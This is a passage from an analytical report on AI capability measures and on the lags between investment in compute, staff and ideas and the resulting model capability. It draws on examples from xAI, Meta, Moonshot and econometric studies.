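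Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, infers time horizons from models' ECI scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for tasks inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR did not measure these horizons and the companies may define a task differently. But different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

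### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the oldest of the three measures and the simplest to calculate. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average penalty for the tokens that really came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [ ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N ]

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token in the test text, and N is the number of tokens. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it typically gives one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Laboratories often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so it would be 2 and 4 in these cases.

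Laboratories rarely shared their models' losses until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards. He proposed that laboratories use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's losses since Claude 1. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both disclosures, Pachocki favours loss because it covers broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and can be measured before the reinforcement learning stage.

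Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but showed how badly it can track the finished model's capability. The table gives loss and AECI for models from both companies. The losses are comparable only within a company, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
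|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have nearly equal losses, but the last scores more than ten points above the first. OpenAI's scores rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Reinforcement learning explains most of this mismatch between loss and score, because it improves the model after the developer has measured the loss.

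The relationship between loss and AECI is also unstable among the newest models. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by only 0.002 and AECI rose by 4.7 points, but between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.006 and AECI rose by 2 points. 机器之心 reports that METR found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's figures, where loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, without a comparable speed-up in ECI.

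The choice of output measure partly determines which inputs look productive. The compute that a laboratory used for reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3 barely improved loss, but it raised AECI more than the pretraining of GPT-4.5 did. Forecasters can reasonably relate pretraining compute to loss, but to forecast finished models they need to use AECI or the time horizon and count the compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. These two measures don't agree perfectly either. Epoch AI dates the 2024 acceleration six months later on the time horizon than on AECI.

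Loss could also become a worse measure if laboratories adopted Pachocki's limits. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look higher, for instance by changing how the training run ends, at almost no commercial cost because customers never use the model at that stage. Making a finished model look weaker on the index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

### Who can see the numbers

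Outsiders can test only the models that companies release, which are not their strongest. Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on the AECI, and another in November that scored 186.3. Its strongest released model in early December, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A series built from public releases would show Anthropic passing 180 points at least two months later than it did.

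METR got closer than most outsiders when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

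## How long does it take money to become capability in AI?

An AI laboratory can take from a few months to four years to turn new money into a better model, depending mostly on what has to be built first. Delays add up across building the data centre, getting the chips, training the model and preparing it for release. New staff and new ideas also have their own delays.

### Data centres and chips

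In an essay from around mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a lab must wait for additional compute at different levels of investment.

| What holds the laboratory up | Investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
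| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, but orders for tens of thousands take longer. Meta waited about six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100s to expand its AI Research SuperCluster, which it had announced in January 2022, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for the later H100.

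When spending exceeds a few billion dollars, data center construction is the constraint. Epoch AI now measures construction times from satellite images and permits, counting from the first visible land clearing to the first sign that a building is running. Without a direct sign, it assumes the building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, provided the cooling and power equipment is there. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. All these figures leave out the negotiation and design work before land clearing, so the lag from the decision to spend is longer.

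Large sites open in stages. The developer Crusoe started building a campus in Abilene, Texas, in 2024 and aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is slower. In its essay, Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* dates the first phase to January 2028.

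Slow construction helps forecasters because gigawatt building sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicts that no site will have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should then return the record capacity to its earlier trend.

### Training and release

Once the chips are running, the final training run takes a few months. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about eight weeks. OpenAI probably spent about four months training GPT-4.5.

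Preparing the model for release takes from six weeks to seven months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after further work on its behaviour and safety. It showed results for its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and, according to Epoch AI's index data, released the model on 16 April 2025. Musk announced the end of Grok 3's pretraining in early January 2025, and xAI released the model on 17 February.

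During that wait, a laboratory's best internal model can be well ahead of anything it has released, as Anthropic's was in late 2026.

### Ideas

Published ideas have taken one to seven years to reach frontier models. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017. A year later, OpenAI released the first GPT model, which used this design.

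Mixture of experts took much longer. In this design, only part of the network processes each token, so a developer can make a model much larger without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. A Google team published a version for large language networks in January 2017. Google had large research models of this kind by 2021, but the design reached leading products later. Press reports in 2023 said that GPT-4 used the design, and Google confirmed it for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024.

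Reinforcement learning on reasoning falls in between. In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a related method that trains a model on whichever of its own worked solutions reach the right answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first large reasoning model, two and a half years later, in September 2024. Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, DeepSeek in January 2025, and xAI and Anthropic in February. These rivals had probably started before they saw o1, so the work likely took them longer than the three to five months between its release and theirs.

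Part of the delay before an idea is used is time spent waiting for enough compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, notes that many people had predicted something like reasoning models, but the method worked only after models had become large enough. These three ideas are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having reached frontier models and most published ideas never do.

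### Do lead times grow with scale?

Epoch AI used the table of lead times to argue that growth in compute would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. Investors can't be sure that a thousandfold expansion will be profitable, so they will fund it in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the revenue from each step before funding the next. Each tenfold step also adds about a year to the lead time, because the laboratory has to move from buying chips to constructing buildings, then power plants, then chip factories.

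These delays add up when a laboratory finishes each expansion before funding the next. Three tenfold expansions would take 4.5 years at 1.5 years each, or 7.5 years if they took 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 years. Epoch AI applied this idea to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

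The figure of one year per tenfold step is rough. Near the end of the essay, Epoch AI uses eight months for the same quantity and says four months is plausible.

A laboratory can also offset slower growth in its total compute for a while by giving a larger share of its chips to training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, and the arithmetic supports that estimate. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and final training runs start at 10 per cent of it, fivefold growth takes their share to 23 per cent after one year and 52 per cent after two. In the third year the runs would need more chips than the laboratory has.

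| Year | Share for final runs | Share left for experiments | Growth of experiment compute in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 90% | – |
| 1 | 23% | 77% | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 52% | 48% | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 117% | None | Impossible |

Faster growth in training runs leaves less for experiments, which slows gains in algorithmic efficiency some time later. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, this is a bad trade-off, and a laboratory might prefer to let its training runs grow more slowly.

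The predicted slowdown hasn't yet appeared in spending, which is still growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Companies ordered new sites before they had seen the revenue from the previous ones, which Epoch AI had expected investors to avoid. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic also paid a premium for short-term compute, which let it add capacity without waiting for construction. The industry as a whole can't do this, because chips have to be installed before anyone can rent them.

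The pause in record-breaking sites until late 2027 fits the argument about lead times, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown because Epoch AI expects a return to trend afterwards and companies increasingly spread large jobs over several sites. Epoch AI has good evidence that large projects take longer. Its conclusion that growth must slow depends on how patient investors are, and investors were less cautious in 2026 than Epoch AI assumed.

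### xAI, Meta and Moonshot

Laboratories whose inputs changed abruptly show the lag more directly. For each, the table gives the next major model after the change and its ECI score. The last column gives how many months earlier another company's model had first reached that score.

| Laboratory | Change in inputs | Next major model | Time between | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Colossus cluster running, September 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 5 months | 139 | 2 |
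| Meta | New laboratory and staff, mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | 155 | 4 |
| Moonshot | US rule on overseas chips, November 2026 | Kimi K4, perhaps mid-2027 | About 8 months | None yet | – |

Estimates of how many months a model is behind the frontier are only rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Muse Spark is 151 to 162 points, and it finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the range covers nearly ten months of progress.

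xAI built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in Memphis, in 122 days, and Musk announced in early September 2024 that it was running. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck, quotes xAI as saying it was told the job would take 24 months. xAI saved time by moving into a former Electrolux factory, so the 122 days don't show how fast a cluster can be built on empty land. Grok 3 came about nine and a half months after work on the cluster began.

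Grok 3 scored eight points higher than Grok 2 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about 12 times the training compute. But DeepSeek's R1, released four weeks before Grok 3, had about the same score as Grok 3 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. DeepSeek made R1 by adding reasoning training to V3, which raised the score by nearly seven points and used about 6 per cent more compute. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, whose smaller Grok 3 mini scored 141 when it reasoned at length. Still, a forecaster who knew only the size of the clusters would have wrongly expected a large gap between the two companies.

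xAI's position afterwards moved around in a way that chips don't explain. Grok 4 equalled o3's score in July 2025, three months after o3 came out. In April 2026 Grok 4.3 was eight months behind. By July xAI was part of SpaceX, and Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put its new model 16 points above Grok 4.3 on a separate index.

**Meta.** Meta already had large clusters, so its case is mostly about people. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, a level OpenAI had passed seven months earlier. That summer Meta founded Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from its rivals. It also spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI (Fortune, 2026) and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work.

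The new team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training software, model design and data. According to Fortune, the company claims it can now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 with an ECI score of 155, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached in December 2025. The article *Life After Llama* notes that Muse Spark was weaker at coding and agentic tasks.

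Nine months is the closest thing to a public figure for how long new hires take to produce a frontier-level model, and it is probably an upper limit on how long a single researcher takes to become useful. The rebuilding was also a one-off, and Meta's next two versions followed in July and August. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gives the three models scores of 43, 51 and 54 on its own index. A forecaster who took nine months as Meta's normal lag would have greatly underestimated its progress that summer.

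At Chinese laboratories, a shortage of compute can limit access to new models. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Four days later, Shen reported that the company had suspended new subscriptions because it lacked compute (*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026).

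Moonshot had depended on Nvidia chips in other countries. In July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of using restricted chips in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. Suppliers of American chips to a foreign data centre now need a licence if the data centre provides firms from China and other embargoed countries with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

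A cluster of 750 H100s is very little compute for a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second and was busy 30 per cent of the time, the cluster would need about ten months to train the model.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January, and the loss of compute would first show in Moonshot's releases about two months after the rule took effect. Laboratories can rent compute with almost no lead time, so they can lose it as quickly as they got it.

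Chips are only part of the explanation. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, and one source attributes part of the delay to American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new rule could push the release into 2027. These laboratories use the output of American models as a research input, which doesn't appear in any budget. The laboratories can also adapt. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a smaller model, on 23 November, and says it matches models three or four times its size.

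ECI scores for Moonshot's earlier models show that it was catching up before the rule. Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind in November 2025, K2.5 almost six in January 2026 and K2.6 five in April. Epoch AI has no score for K3 in its published data, but *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* puts it at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. The true gaps may be wider, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them harder for benchmarks. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under the controls.

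Nobody can check these predictions until 2027. They will be a useful test because the date of the change is exact and Moonshot's expectation is on record.

### Adding up the stages

| Stage | Dated example | Range | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to working data centre | Abilene, 2024 to 2026 | 4 months to 3.6 years | Chip orders, hiring, experiments on older chips |
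| Chip order to delivery | Meta's 10,000 A100s, about 2022 | Near zero if rented, about 6 months if bought | Construction |
| Working cluster to finished training run | GPT-4.5, May to September 2024 | 2 to 4 months | Later phases of construction |
| Finished run to release | GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023 | 6 weeks to 7 months | Work on the next model |
| New team to first model | Meta, mid-2025 to April 2026 | About 9 months | Construction and chip delivery |
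| Published idea to frontier model | Transformer, 2017 to 2018 | 1 to 7 years | Every other stage |

Some stages can overlap, but others must happen in sequence. A laboratory can't train on chips without power or release a model it hasn't trained, but it can order chips and test new methods on its old cluster while its data center is being built. The total lag is the sum of only the stages that must follow each other, and it depends on how the laboratory gets its compute.

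| How the laboratory gets its compute | Wait for compute | Training and release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents it | About zero | 4 to 11 months | 4 to 11 months |
| Buys chips for an existing building | 6 months | 4 to 11 months | 10 to 17 months |
| Builds a data centre | 1 to 2 years | 4 to 11 months | 16 to 35 months |
| Builds a very large site or a power plant | 2 to 3 years | 4 to 11 months | 28 to 47 months |

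Colossus took over six months less than the shortest time in the range for a new data centre, and Hyperion may well take longer than the range for a very large site. Ordering chips only after finishing the building would add another half year. A new hire or a published idea adds to these totals only if it is the last thing the laboratory is waiting for, as the new team was at Meta.

As in manufacturing, the lag is shorter when measured from the average dollar spent than from the start of the project. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Suppose a company spends the other $14 billion evenly over 18 months of construction and pays for the hardware three months before opening. The average dollar is then spent about five months before the site opens. Adding 4 to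 11 months for training and release gives a lag of 9 to 16 months, compared with 22 to 29 from the start of construction. A forecaster who works from accounts will therefore find a shorter lag than one who works from announcements of the same project. The chips also keep training models for years, and a full distributed lag would have to include those years.

### Why AI is faster than farming and medicine

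Even the slowest of these routes is fast compared with public farm research, whose effect on productivity peaks after about 24 years. The four to eleven months on rented chips is closer to the short lag between companies' research spending and their patents. Drugs take much longer than either. Epoch AI's researchers noted in 2025 that the drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 were already in development.

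An AI laboratory can run many experiments at once, test the finished model in days and copy it at almost no cost, while a plant breeder has to wait for the crop to grow and a drug company has to follow patients through one trial before starting the next. The arrival of an AI capability also doesn't depend on customers adopting the model.

Construction and power supply remain slow in AI, and better software doesn't directly remove that wait. This lag is unusual because it grows with the size of the investment. A data centre ten times the size takes longer to build, whereas a drug trial doesn't last longer because its sponsor has ten times the money. If spending keeps growing at its present rate, a larger share of it will go to construction and power, so a lag measured on 2024 models may be too short for 2030 models.

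## Can the lag be estimated from AI's own history?

Building permits, satellite images and release dates measure the later part of the lag in AI, from ordering chips to releasing a model. They don't cover the research stage, the time between a laboratory paying for experiments and having a better method. Economists measured that stage in farming and manufacturing by comparing results with past spending. The same comparison has revealed very little about AI, mainly because the inputs have grown so steadily.

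### Why steady growth hides the lag

Suppose an input X grows by the same factor G every year. Last year's input was then X(t)/G and the input two years ago was X(t)/G², so a distributed lag over three years becomes:

w₁X(t−1) + w₂X(t−2) + w₃X(t−3) = X(t) × [ w₁/G + w₂/G² + w₃/G³ ]

The bracket contains only the weights and the growth factor, so it has the same value every year. Any weighted sum of past inputs therefore equals today's input times a constant. A regression can estimate the size of the effect multiplied by that constant, but not either one separately.

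Suppose a laboratory's research compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. With a one-year lag, this year's results depend on compute equal to 30 per cent of today's. With a two-year lag the figure is 9 per cent, and with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the last three years it is 11 per cent. In all three cases, the compute that results depend on grows 3.3-fold a year. A model that assumes a two-year lag will therefore fit the data as well as one that assumes a one-year lag, but will estimate that each unit of compute does 3.3 times as much.

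The lag becomes visible when growth changes. In the table, compute grows 3.3-fold a year until 2027 and then doubles each year, and output is proportional to past compute. The table gives each quantity's growth factor over the previous year.

| Year | Compute | Output, one-year lag | Output, two-year lag | Output, lag spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
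| 2028 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2029 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 2030 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2031 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The date at which output slows gives the lag, and the way it slows gives some idea of the weights.

A forecast made before the slowdown depends heavily on a lag that nobody could measure. Suppose the target is 11 times the level reached at the start of 2028. On the old trend, it arrives at the start of 2030. If compute growth falls as in the table and the slowdown takes effect immediately, the target arrives in mid-2031. With a one-year lag it arrives around September 2030, and with a two-year lag it still arrives at the start of 2030, because the slowdown has not yet taken effect. Whitfill and colleagues assume no lag when they forecast a one-month time horizon for 2033. With the same projections of OpenAI's compute, any lag would bring that date forward.

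Even after a slowdown, it would be hard to tell when it began. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. If the doubling time lengthened to a year, the time horizon would be a factor of 1.65 below the old trend after one year and 2.7 below after two. The lower limit of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a factor of 2.3 below the central figure, so a measurement that imprecise would show the slowdown clearly only towards the end of the second year. Combining measurements of several models would show it sooner.

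The Jones law of motion could also produce a gradual slowdown, even if research takes effect immediately. With λ = 1 and inputs that double every year, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency moves halfway to its new value in about a year, which looks much like the last column of the table.

Economists met the same problem in company research long before AI. Hall's *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (2007) shows that when spending grows steadily, the knowledge stock is current spending times a constant. For a laboratory whose budget grows 3.3-fold a year, the stock is 1.35 times this year's spending if knowledge loses 15 per cent of its value annually, and 1.18 times if it loses half. Both stocks grow equally fast, so we can't tell from output which rate of loss is right.

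### How much information the data hold

Real series are never perfectly smooth, so the practical question is how much information their small irregularities carry. Erdil and colleagues give the rule of thumb that when two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, n observations are worth only n × (1 − ρ²) for telling their effects apart.

In the American data from 1948 to 2014, productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. The 67 yearly observations are therefore equivalent to about three, which is too few to estimate λ and β separately, though their ratio r can be estimated from the two growth rates alone.

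Estimating a lag requires separating the effect of this year's input from that of last year's, but the two inputs are usually very similar. In Hall's data on American manufacturers, the correlation between R&D spending in one year and the next is 0.99, so fifty years of records provide about as much information as one independent observation.

AI has far fewer than fifty years of records. Whitfill and colleagues built a series of OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and had to guess which chips the company used, how heavily it used them and what they cost. On a logarithmic scale the series is roughly a straight line, with nearly the same slope as the time horizon. Results are scarce too, because only a model that sets a new record moves the frontier. Epoch AI counts 17 such models on its index in the four years to December 2025.

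The different inputs also rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, regresses capability on training compute and release date, with the date standing for better algorithms. The regression implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 20-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 40. According to the paper, this split is hard to trust because compute and algorithms improved so closely in step, although its other methods gave broadly similar results. Separating the effects of each input in several past years is harder still than separating two inputs in the same year.

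One way round this is to compare models that differ in only one input. Whitfill and colleagues did so with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Within each family, the models used the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute, so better methods can't explain the differences between them. Time horizon rose roughly in line with compute on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. But this comparison can't be used to estimate the lag, because it doesn't compare earlier spending with later spending.

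Chess software is a more encouraging case. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, a free chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They measured research input by the number of trials, based on test games, that its developers ran each day. This number changed much less regularly than the engine's progress. A model in which research effort mattered fitted significantly better than one in which it did not, with a p-value of 0.004, compared with 0.13 for the American economy. Its advantage was small when they fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. An input that varies irregularly can still be tied to its results, but AI laboratories' compute has shown little such irregularity.

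### Money follows good models

The regression also assumes that spending causes progress. In AI, progress also causes spending, because a laboratory with a better model earns and raises more money, then buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models of AI progress, where higher economic output funds more investment in compute.

A laboratory's compute and capability could rise together as closely as they do in the real data even if compute had no effect on its research. Its staff's good ideas could improve its models, better models could raise its revenue, and it could spend half that revenue on compute. A regression would then attribute all the progress to compute.

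Reverse causation also distorts the timing. Investors may fund a laboratory's expansion after it releases a strong model, so the money follows the progress. They may also invest before a release because they have seen promising internal results. An economist might then mistake the gap between the investment and the release for a research lag, although the breakthrough came before the investment.

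Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes spending but is otherwise unrelated to progress. Chance differences around the payline served as an instrument for American health research. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish, since people may run more trials when the engine seems promising, but found none they trusted.

The overseas-chip rule that affected Moonshot is close to a natural experiment, because the company didn't choose the cut. But governments restrict chips partly because the models are getting better, and defences against distillation were tightened at about the same time.

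### Fifty years of inputs and outputs

A longer history might help. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put together the longest record, with about five decades of inputs and several measures of output. They relate the two with a standard production function:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is AI research output in a year, K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of researchers. A is a constant that sets the scale for each measure of output.

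For K, they divided official figures on American private investment in computers by the price of computing speed, added up the results over the years and subtracted depreciation. They assumed that AI research always used the same share of the resulting stock. For L, they used census counts of computer scientists and systems analysts, which cover every tenth year before 2000 and every year after that.

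Douglas and Verstyuk set the weights on researchers and computing power from income shares, not from the AI data. In competitive markets, an input's share of income equals its weight in this equation. In 2017, pay made up about 80 per cent of the value added in America's research and development services industry, so they gave researchers 0.8 and computing power the other 0.2. They fitted only the constant A, once for each measure. This avoids reverse causation, because they never regress output on inputs.

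| Measure of output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents per year | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers per year | 26 | 0.88 |
| Rating of the best chess program | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of 8,858 benchmark and dataset combinations | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image recognition benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

R² is the share of the variation in output that the model accounts for, and the values are high for an equation with one fitted number. The model also explains why papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled about every two. With a weight of 0.2, five doublings of compute, which take about ten years, contribute one doubling of output.

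Trending series often give a high R², though. Douglas and Verstyuk compared their model with a doubling of output every two years, which is easy to beat. A steady exponential curve fitted to each output would have been a harder test.

Benchmark results improved much faster than the model implies, doubling about every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect the cause is the model's assumption that AI's share of computing was constant. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022, so the share probably grew a lot. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months over that period. With a weight of 0.2, that growth would double output every two and a half years, close to the benchmark rate.

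The model has no research lag, so each year's output depends on the computers and researchers of the same year. A lag couldn't be detected anyway, because it would only change the constant A. If research took five years to have an effect and computing power doubled every two years, the compute that mattered would always be 5.7 times smaller than the current year's. Predicted output would be 1.4 times lower in every year, and a larger A would cancel the difference.

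The AI winters might have helped estimate the lag, since funding fell in 1974–1980 and again from 1987. Douglas and Verstyuk note that these years don't stand out in their results. But they have only one observation per decade for that period, and their inputs cover all American computing, which a cut in AI funding would hardly have changed.

### The acceleration of 2024

The trend break that Epoch AI found in its capabilities index offers the best chance of measuring a lag. If some input sped up before the index did, the time between the two breaks would be an estimate of the lag.

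Epoch AI fitted the scores of the 17 record-setting models with two straight lines that meet at a single date. The best fit put that date at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random 2,000 times, two lines fitted better than a single line in 80 to 90 per cent of the samples, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, so an acceleration is likely but not certain.

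The date is much less certain, with a 90 per cent range from March 2023 to August 2024. Even if an input had sped up on an exactly known day, the lag would be uncertain by 17 months, which is longer than the wait from renting chips to releasing a model.

The break would also need a large change in inputs. Suppose each doubling of research compute adds the same number of points to the index, and compute had been tripling every year. For progress to become 1.85 times as fast, as in Epoch AI's best fit, compute would have had to start growing 7.6-fold a year. No known series shows such a jump. OpenAI's research compute follows a fairly straight line through the period, and its power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Growth in AI chip sales slowed in 2024.

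An input could still have sped up. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, progress became only 1.3 times as fast, and input growth of about fourfold a year would have been enough to cause that. A change that small might not show up in these records. They also have little data for the years that matter most, because Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's power capacity begin only at the end of 2023.

A new method, the training of reasoning models, explains the acceleration better. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, using only the data up to a given date, and scored each curve on the models released afterwards. On three of the four measures, the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

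The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. This explanation could still hold, because fitting two lines that must meet places the break too early if progress really jumped. Suppose the index rose 8.3 points a year until mid-September 2024, jumped by three points and then rose 15.5 points a year. Extended backwards, the new line crosses the old one in mid-April 2024, so the April estimate fits a jump in September quite well.

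One input, the compute used for reinforcement learning on reasoning, did change sharply around 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining for o3, and between 10 and 100 per cent for Grok 4, released three months later. Nobody has a full data series for this compute, but one would probably show an effect within months, because the models came out soon after the laboratories began using the method at scale.

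That short interval is the time needed to apply a method that already existed. The laboratories had funded the research behind it earlier and haven't published the dates, so the break is weak evidence of how long that research took. The cause of the break is also slightly uncertain, because laboratories began using more reinforcement learning, more compute to run their models and longer written reasoning within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

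Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is harder still to use, because AI systems were by then doing some of the research.

### Comparing laboratories

Comparing laboratories can in principle reveal a lag even when each one's compute grows steadily. Suppose two laboratories have the same compute today, but one's has been growing fourfold a year and the other's threefold, like the compute spending of Anthropic and OpenAI. A year ago the first had a quarter of today's amount and the second had a third. If compute takes a year to have an effect, the faster-growing laboratory's models reflect 25 per cent less compute than the other's and should be slightly worse.

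But laboratories differ by far more than 25 per cent for other reasons. DeepSeek's R1 equalled Grok 3 with roughly a hundredth of the training compute, so a 25 per cent gap would be undetectable. A separate constant for each laboratory, as in the patent studies, could account for its permanent efficiency, but under steady growth that constant would also absorb the effect of the lag.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the most direct use of differences between laboratories. They collected staff numbers, pay, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024, which gave them 27 observations. They asked whether compute can replace researchers and did not measure capability, so the study can't give a lag, though it does show that such data can settle little.

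If a company responds to rising pay and cheaper chips by using much more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu's first version found this, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.6. Their second version added training compute to the regression to account for experiments growing with the leading models. The estimate fell to −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero and would mean that compute can't replace researchers at all.

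Part of the reason is that they had no figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, so the second version partly relates training compute to itself. They list the unreliable data, the small number of companies and reverse causation among the study's weaknesses, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results inconclusive.

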